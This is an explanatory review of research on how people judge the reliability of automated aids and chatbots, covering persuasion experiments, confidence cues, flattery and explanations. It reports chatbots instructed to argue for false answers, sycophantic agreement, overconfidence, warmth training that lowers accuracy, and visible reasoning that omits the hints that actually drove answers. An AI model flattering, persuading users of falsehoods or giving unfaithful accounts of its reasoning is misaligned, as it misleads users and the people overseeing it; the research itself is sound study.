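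Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used data from three experiments in which students identified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's accuracy sometimes changed without warning. In one experiment, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. On average, the estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind and never fully reached it. They also depended heavily on the aid's most recent results.

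One of the models that Strickland and colleagues tested, called the delta rule, produces this pattern:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a person moves her estimate of the aid's accuracy a tenth of the way toward the latest result, which counts as 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong. If her estimate is 90%, one error lowers it to 81%, and the aid then has to be right about six times in a row to bring it back to 90%. Someone who gave equal weight to all of the aid's results, and had seen it be right 36 times out of 40, would lower her estimate only from 90% to 88% after an error.

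If people learn in this way, a single error by a good machine will affect their trust much more than a single success, even if they don't dislike machines. Giving extra weight to recent results is useful when a machine's accuracy may have changed, but if the accuracy is constant, it makes their estimate of it fluctuate needlessly.

Ratings of trust may change more slowly than estimates of accuracy. In an experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust depended on how reliable the machine was at the start but did not follow later changes in its reliability. But participants' performance rose and fell with the machine's, which suggests that they kept relying on it.

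People also often underestimate the accuracy of imperfect aids, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. It cites evidence that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid. Dixon and colleagues' results fit this, since their imperfect alarms were right 60% of the time. But the threshold can't apply everywhere, because an alarm's usefulness also depends on the base rate and on which mistakes it makes.

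### What experiments with simple machines leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the machine did one fixed task. A fault detector's record is good evidence of how well it will detect the next fault, if conditions stay the same. A chatbot does many tasks and can be good at one but poor at another, as the tests of medical advice showed.

The machines also gave short answers, such as a beep, a number or the name of a ship. The students in Strickland and colleagues' experiment could learn how accurate the aid was because each answer was clearly right or wrong, and the researchers showed them which. Someone who asks for advice about a career may wait years to find out whether it was good, and even then may not know what would have happened otherwise.

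The machines in these experiments also could not argue for their advice. Jones and colleagues point out that earlier experiments gave people advice as a simple signal or a fixed piece of text. A student who doubted an alarm had to look at the gauge, which provided independent evidence. A person who doubts a chatbot can ask it to explain its answer, but a persuasive explanation may come from the same error as the answer.

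## Whether people's reliance on chatbots follows the chatbots' accuracy

A chatbot's arguments could help users judge its accuracy, because a wrong answer may be harder to defend than a right one, but the arguments could also make wrong answers more convincing. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn to rely on a chatbot that is usually right and ignore one that is usually wrong.

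### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in text chats of up to five minutes, and could change their answer after each chat. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four chats it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many participants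 switched to the adviser's answer in that chat.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were confidently right about | 67% | – | 21% |
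| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | One they were confidently right about | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | One they were confident about | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | One they were confident about | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants relied more on an adviser with a good record when they learned the right answer after each conversation, but without this feedback the record made no detectable difference. The 48% and 38% in the third experiment are too close to show that people preferred the bad adviser. That experiment is the best evidence that feedback matters, because the researchers decided at random who received it.

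Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint when earlier hints had been right and 6% when they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from feedback whether a source is reliable even if it gives no arguments. Arguing made the adviser more persuasive overall, but there was no clear evidence that it helped people tell a good adviser from a bad one.

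### How well people used the feedback

A simple rule gives a standard for judging these results. Someone who starts with no opinion of an adviser, and has seen it be right r times out of n, can estimate the chance that its next answer is right as

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

After four right answers out of four, the estimate is 83%. After none out of four, it is 17%.

In the first experiment, half of the participants were wrong about the last question before discussing it. They therefore had good reason to follow the adviser that had always been right and to reject the one that had always been wrong. Nearly all followed the accurate adviser, but 61% also followed the inaccurate one. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers.

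Participants did better in the third experiment, although the adviser was always wrong in the last conversation. They were 95% confident in their own answers, but across the experiments 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant's answer has a 55% chance of being right and the adviser disagrees. The adviser then has about an 80% chance of being right if its record is perfect, and about a 14% chance if it has always been wrong. The shares of participants who switched were fairly close to these figures, at 67% for the good adviser and 21% for the bad one. Those who followed the good adviser gave up a correct answer, but their trust was reasonable on the evidence they had, and it is the same kind of trust that a dishonest seller with a good rating exploits.

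Reliance also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record with them. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, not a significant increase. Feedback therefore worked mainly by reducing people's trust in bad advisers.

Even with feedback, participants could not tell why an adviser had been wrong. Those who had the worst adviser in the first experiment thought it was about as likely to have been told to mislead them as to have made mistakes. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes on one subject may still be reliable on another, while one trying to mislead people may do so wherever it has most to gain.

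In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback adopted 81% of the adviser's answers when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood, counting only cases where they had disagreed with it. They resisted many of the false claims but did not become more sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

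Outside the laboratory, feedback comes faster on some tasks than on others. A programmer who soon sees that a chatbot's code runs could come to trust its medical advice too much.

Partial feedback can keep taxi drivers too suspicious of strangers, but it can leave chatbot users too trusting. A user who accepts a false answer without checking it may never learn that it was false.

### Confidence, flattery and human advisers

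People who were right were harder to mislead if they were confident. Jones and colleagues estimate from all four experiments that the chatbot would persuade 82% of people who held a correct answer with 50% confidence, but 60% of those who held it with 90% confidence. Confidence made less difference among people whose answer was wrong (83% and 77%). People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so this protection is weakest when they most need it. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the chatbot, but those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly better.

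Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The odds that the chatbot persuaded someone were about 2.5 times as high when its first message contained flattery. But the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so the chatbot may have flattered some participants more because they already seemed agreeable. Flattery also isn't necessary, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

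In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of GPT-5. After the conversation, participants chose the chatbot's answer in 83% of cases and the human adviser's in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%. Of the participants who spoke to the chatbot, 94% recognised it as an AI system, so its higher figures were not due to people mistaking it for a person.

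The human advisers were not experts and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. A bad explanation can make a right answer look like luck, which may be why a perfect record helped them little. The result shows that people rely more on a chatbot than on a stranger who knows little about the subject, but it is little evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a physics teacher.

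The persuasion rates also don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, nobody was paid for right answers, and the questions were hard. A real chatbot is rarely wrong five times in a row, and when it is wrong, it usually hasn't been told to argue for a falsehood. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply elsewhere, but the only participants who got no feedback were students.

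### When people choose whether to ask and check

Jones and colleagues required participants to talk to the adviser, but in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let people decide whether to consult one. In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could use a chatbot that gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

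Users consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The fact that a user followed an answer was therefore very weak evidence that it was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Users rarely rejected answers, but when they did, it was better evidence that the answer was wrong, with a ratio of 2.8.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the chatbot would make people less accurate overall only if it were right less than about 36% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong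 answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

In the third experiment, half of the participants were paid 20 cents for each right answer and told immediately whether they were right. The share of faulty advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Pay alone may not be enough, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from AI made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money.

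In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and tracked which web pages they opened. Of these people, 82 visited an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did, though some of the 63 asked the chatbot more questions or tried another AI tool. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots less checked more, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have lost trust because of what they found.

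People were more likely to check an ordinary website if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the same belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Checking selectively would be a good strategy if they could tell which questions were hard for a chatbot.

Checking did not always help either. Visiting ordinary websites had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. A second chatbot that has learned from the same misleading pages does not provide an independent check.

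### Looking for faults

Some people try to judge a chatbot by testing it. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 Americans to look for false, questionable or unfair answers. In 551 conversations, the participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found faults.

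Failing to find a fault in a chatbot is good evidence that it has none only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a few casual questions would expose 20% of bad chatbots and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If half of all chatbots are bad, finding nothing wrong with one lowers the chance that it is bad from 50% to only about 46%. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes. A chatbot could pass such tests and still be subtly biased.

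The fact that trust also rose among people who found faults is harder to explain. They may have been too easily impressed, they may have expected something worse, or they may have found the chatbot more useful than they had imagined. A rise in trust is a mistake only if it makes people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy worse.

People can adjust their trust when the evidence is clearer. In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, participants played 50 rounds of a trust game with partners labelled as human or AI, and came to invest more with trustworthy partners and less with untrustworthy ones. Investors in such a game see what they got back after each round, a kind of feedback that someone probing a chatbot for bias doesn't get.

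### Trust in inaccurate medical advice

Patients often can't tell whether medical advice is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a website. They had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer the same questions. Four doctors graded the AI's answers and placed 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

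| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Share of ratings that called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% |

The ratings depended only slightly on accuracy. If an AI answer has a 56% chance of being in the accurate group, learning that a reader considers it valid raises that chance to about 58%. Readers also said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate answers as the accurate ones.

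Three details make the comparison with doctors less alarming. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors tend to answer questions on medical question-and-answer websites voluntarily, and may not have given their best or most thorough answers. Six other doctors, who graded all the answers without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the graders had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

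Participants were imagining themselves as patients, and someone who is really ill might read more carefully or be too frightened to concentrate. Far better models have since replaced GPT-3, so the share of inaccurate answers is out of date. Readers probably still have trouble spotting inaccurate answers, because a better model's remaining errors are likely to be less obvious.

### What users say about trusting and checking

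Users themselves describe a more careful approach. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. About two thirds of the users had noticed such answers. Asked how these affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some said they relied on a chatbot for everyday questions but not for important ones, or did not rely on one for subjects they knew nothing about.

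This is the best evidence that people adjust to a chatbot's weaknesses, but it is self-reported. Only 11% described deliberately varying their trust with the situation. Unchanged trust may also be reasonable for someone who always expected some errors.

One participant reported trusting an answer completely if an error didn't matter, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be right. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because the chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on how it will be used. Users should instead need to be surer before acting when an error matters more, as in Coleman's rule. The participant may well have meant this, which would be a good policy.

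Larger surveys suggest that many people seldom check AI output. Ryser and colleagues cite one by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on it too much. In another survey, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked the output. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, reports that 89.5% of people accept at least some responsibility for checking a chatbot's answers, yet 70.1% check only sometimes, rarely or never.

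Checking only some answers could be the right policy. A user can see whether a suggested synonym fits, but should look up a drug dose. Someone who checked only answers like the one about the dose would count among F-Secure's 70.1%. To show that people check too little, a survey would also need to measure which answers they leave unchecked and how often those are wrong.

### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

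People may state how much they trust AI in general, but they rely on a particular chatbot for a particular question. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in automation before using a chatbot and their trust in that chatbot afterwards. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a similar gap among users of a chatbot that gives voting advice. Most interviewees knew something about the limitations of such chatbots, but few questioned this one's answers. One had a negative view of AI but trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent.

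A single trust score can also combine different opinions. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed two waves of surveys in China and the United States, with 1,546 and 1,426 responses. They found that people's trust had four parts: emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. Someone who thinks a chatbot is highly competent but worries about her privacy might report little trust in it and still follow its tax advice.

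Knowing how accurate people think a chatbot is isn't enough to predict whether they will rely on it. A student who thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time should use its answer if her own guess has a 50% chance of being right, but a patient who thinks it is right 95% of the time should still see a doctor about chest pain. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes to measure. A person can doubt an answer and still act on it because checking it is too much trouble.

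Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments sometimes judged an adviser accurately but did not act on that judgement. In the first experiment, those with the worst adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed its advice. In the second, participants without feedback correctly reported that the best adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but they had relied on all three equally. One possible reason is that the researchers asked for these ratings after the last conversation. During a conversation, participants are thinking about billiard balls and may consider the adviser's record only when asked about it. Levine's truth-default theory would predict the same.

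Stated preferences and ratings can also differ because they concern different things. When Joshua Wenger and his colleagues let people choose between an empathetic reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, they chose the person 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. People were rating the words, but their choice may also reflect the effort behind a person's reply. Someone could reasonably prefer a clumsy message from a friend to a better one from a chatbot, and still ask the chatbot for help answering the friend.

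## Whether cues that work for people work for AI systems

A friend's long, careful reply shows that she took some trouble over it, but the length of a chatbot's reply doesn't show this, because a chatbot can produce a page almost as easily as a sentence. Many other cues also depend on facts about people, such as the way doubt slows their answers, and may mean something different, or nothing, when a machine displays them. The usefulness of some cues, such as a record of past answers, depends much less on whether a person or a machine produced them.

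### Confidence and speed

People tend to be more confident in their answers when they are right, and they hesitate when they are in doubt. A quick, firm answer is therefore some evidence that the speaker knows, although a practised liar can fake it.

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested how people read these signs in machines. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched others decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed some choices came from a person and others from a robot, but the researchers generated both sets from the same records of human performance, so the choices were equally fast and accurate in both.

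Participants rated the robot as more confident, and the gap appeared in most of the other versions too.

| What participants watched | Confidence they saw in the AI | Confidence they saw in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, at human speed | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, at machine-like speed | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a pattern, with the AI described as an algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
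| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Participants also took quicker answers as a sign of greater confidence, whether they came from a person or a robot, though the effect was slightly stronger for the robot. In another experiment, participants made a choice, received advice and could then change their minds. When the advice contradicted their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if equally accurate advice came from a person.

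The last experiment looked for the cause. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw which answers were correct. The researchers then set the accuracy of both to 65% and stopped showing the results. Participants still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident (59 against 55). Colombatto and Fleming conclude that people see confidence in machines because they expect machines to be accurate. This would explain why the gap disappeared for emotions, where people may not expect machines to do better.

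The researchers rightly call this an illusion of confidence, because the behaviour was identical. But it isn't foolish to expect a machine to be good at finding faint patterns, and participants in the last experiment had evidence that one algorithm was better. The expectation does harm when someone applies it to a task the machine does poorly, because every answer then looks more certain than it should.

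Speed is probably a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy. Its response time depends on the computers it runs on, how many people are using them, and how long the answer is. A model that reasons step by step may take longer over a harder question, so a long wait could be a weak sign of difficulty.

A chatbot's stated confidence is not a safe guide to its accuracy either. Colombatto and Fleming cite evidence that some models express more confidence as a task gets harder, whereas people express less. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and chatbots answered trivia questions, made predictions and recognised images. People who had done badly lowered their estimates of how well they had done, but the chatbots often became more overconfident. Gemini, which performed worst of the models, gave itself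 the highest rating.

### What models know and what readers think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, which users normally don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to measure the model's internal confidence, and compared it with the confidence of people who saw the model's words but not the probabilities. In the two main experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

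The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The model had useful information about its own accuracy that its explanations did not include.

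They also found a calibration gap: participants' estimates were further from the models' true accuracy than the models' internal probabilities were. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. But the size of this gap depends on the base rate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Even someone who knew how often such models are right on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy here. A wrong base rate does less to explain the discrimination gap, because a reader who assumes one can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

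The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Much better models have since replaced all three. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone does not make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Length and detail

Someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, and liars give slightly fewer details than honest people, so length is a weak but real cue to whether a person can be trusted. A chatbot can write at length whether or not its answer is right.

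In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have picked the right answer 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

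Detail can also hide what is missing. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, using ChatGPT advice from which the researchers had removed one key step per event. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but failed to check it thoroughly and missed important information. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

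An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because readers have nothing on the page to doubt. Participants might have done better if the researchers had inserted a mistake. But omissions are also hard to notice outside the laboratory, where someone reading a tidy list of ten steps has no sign that an eleventh is missing.

### Displayed confidence

A system could label each answer with a confidence level, so that users don't have to guess it from the system's style. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested such labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The scripted advice was right on half of the puzzles, compared with 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

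Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where its confidence label was a good guide (high on right advice or low on wrong advice), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. Participants tended to accept wrong advice labeled high-confidence and reject right advice labeled low-confidence. The researchers' measure of resistance to right advice was more than ten times as high for low-confidence labels as for high-confidence ones.

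The experiment compares puzzles, not an honest system with a misleading one. Every participant saw both kinds of label from the same adviser. The label pointed the right way on only 8 of the 15 puzzles where it was high or low, so it was close to worthless overall, yet people followed it. Because people take confidence labels seriously, a label that nobody has tested against the system's real accuracy could easily do more harm than no label.

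### Warmth

Warmth in a person is some evidence of benevolence. It is weak evidence in a stranger, because a swindler can be charming for an hour, but stronger in someone who has been kind for years, even when it took some sacrifice. A chatbot may be warm because its developers chose that style.

Training an AI system to sound warm can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. It rose by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and by 11 points when the user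 stated a false belief.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on the knowledge test. A buyer who relied on those scores would have seen little sign of the problem.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the extra errors might come from the training conversations rather than the warm tone. It calls for a comparison with models trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues had made a similar comparison by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. This makes the conversations alone an unlikely cause, but a cold style is not neutral, and the two sets of replies may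 have differed in more than warmth.

The experiment shows that making a particular model warmer can make it less accurate. It doesn't show that warm chatbots on the market are less accurate than cold ones, because the company with the best model may also give it the friendliest manner. A user has no good reason to trust a chatbot more for being either kind or rude.

### Agreement and flattery

A sensible friend's agreement is evidence that a person is right if the friend would have objected to a mistake. A chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence because chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

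Suppose 60% of a woman's opinions on some subject are right. A frank adviser agrees with 80% of her right opinions and 20% of her wrong ones, while a flattering adviser agrees with 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| What the adviser does | Chance that she is right, frank adviser | Chance that she is right, flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 86% | 64% |
| Disagrees | 27% | 27% |

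The flatterer's agreement is worth almost nothing, but its rare disagreement is worth as much as the frank adviser's.

Chatbots endorse many opinions and actions they shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a website where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users of the site had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but in 51% of cases the models said the writer was not at fault. The users' verdict is a fair guide to what a frank outsider would say, though it could be mistaken about who was in the wrong.

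In one later experiment, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that flattered them or did not. Those who got the flattering chatbot became surer they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a later version of the research covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

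Making an AI system more agreeable does not always make people trust it more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. About 400 people discussed political questions with one of the versions or asked it for feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the agreeable versions above the ordinary one, possibly because it already agreed with users so often.

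People also notice flattery when it is heavy enough. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants could tell more flattering responses from less flattering ones, and in most conditions they did not find the most flattering responses the warmest. Moderate flattery is therefore probably the most likely to mislead people.

Subjects such as a four-day working week have no right answer, so Naveed and Fain's participants could not see that the frank version was more accurate. It may simply have seemed argumentative, so they were not necessarily choosing pleasant falsehoods over the truth. The result is still a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* explains that replies matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training for such ratings can reduce truthfulness. Because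 this training rewards being trusted more directly than being right, a model can acquire a trustworthy manner without anyone intending to deceive, unlike an impostor, who copies the signs of honesty on purpose.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

Asking someone to explain an answer is a good way to tell if they are bluffing, because a bluffer has to invent reasons on the spot and may struggle. It works less well on a chatbot, which can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

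*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations generally increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept both doesn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It can still help a reader who checks its steps, since a false step may be easier to spot than a false conclusion.

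Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning they produce before answering. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, review research on how people respond to it. Seeing correct reasoning made people more trusting and more willing to take the advice. But trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, and less on the quality of the reasoning. Even explanations that did not reflect how the system had reached its answer increased trust.

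A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models built to reason step by step. They put hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

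These models are no longer current, and the tests used hints designed to be easy to leave out. Visible reasoning may be more complete when a problem is too hard to solve without writing down the steps. People's accounts of their own choices, such as the taxi drivers', can also be incomplete, but listeners usually have a lifetime's experience with human excuses and little with a model's.

### Sources, inconsistencies and disclaimers

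Naming a source is risky for a person, because the listener can look it up, but not for a chatbot, which may cite a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support what it wrote. Looking up the source works equally well for people and chatbots.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and gives a source with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Seeing a source then raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 84%. If the source supports the answer for 85% of all right answers and 10% of all wrong ones, a user who opens it and finds support can be 97% sure the answer is right.

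In Kim and colleagues' experiment, checkable sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones. But a reader may not have time to use them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that matches each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks claims that have none. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but they edited its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and some found the display cluttered. The study is small, but it suggests that better evidence can change how much people trust an AI without changing how they use its answers.

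Contradictions are a useful sign of unreliability in both people and AI systems. If a witness tells two conflicting stories, or a chatbot gives two incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. Kim and colleagues identified inconsistencies as a cue that can alert people to unreliable answers.

Users can look for inconsistencies by asking the same question again in a new conversation. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and it repeats its answer in 95% of cases when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. A matching second answer raises the chance that the first was right to 88%, while a different answer lowers it to 29%. A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match because a model can keep repeating the same mistake.

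A standard disclaimer, such as a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, appears beside every answer. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so it cannot help users pick out the wrong answers. It can only lower their trust in all the answers, which helps if that trust was too high. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite evidence that simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. However, Colombatto and colleagues told all their participants that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested that they consider checking important information, and people still missed the steps that had been removed from the advice.

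More specific warnings are more promising. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an experiment in which highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer helped people catch errors. Like Fregosi and colleagues' labels, these highlights help only if the highlighted parts are wrong more often than the rest.

### Track record and character

A record of past conduct is useful if whatever produced it stays the same, which is roughly true of people because they change slowly. A doctor who recognises rare illnesses probably also knows when a patient should go to hospital. Everyday honesty was fairly stable in the 91-day diary study, though it predicts conduct less well when the stakes are higher.

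AI models' skills are less predictable than people's. In the randomised study of medical advice, the models were far better at naming the condition than at choosing the right course of action. Few doctors would show such a gap, so a patient who judged a chatbot as she would a doctor could easily be misled.

Instructions can also completely change how a model behaves. Companies that build products on a model usually write instructions that users never see. Naveed and Fain tested their versions of GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer.

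| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy ahead of agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Put agreement ahead of accuracy | 8.7% |

The instructions were extreme, and a company would have little reason to use the last one. But the same model produced all three results, so a model's name alone doesn't show which track record applies. People can follow bad orders too, but most would find it hard to become ten times less accurate at an employer's request.

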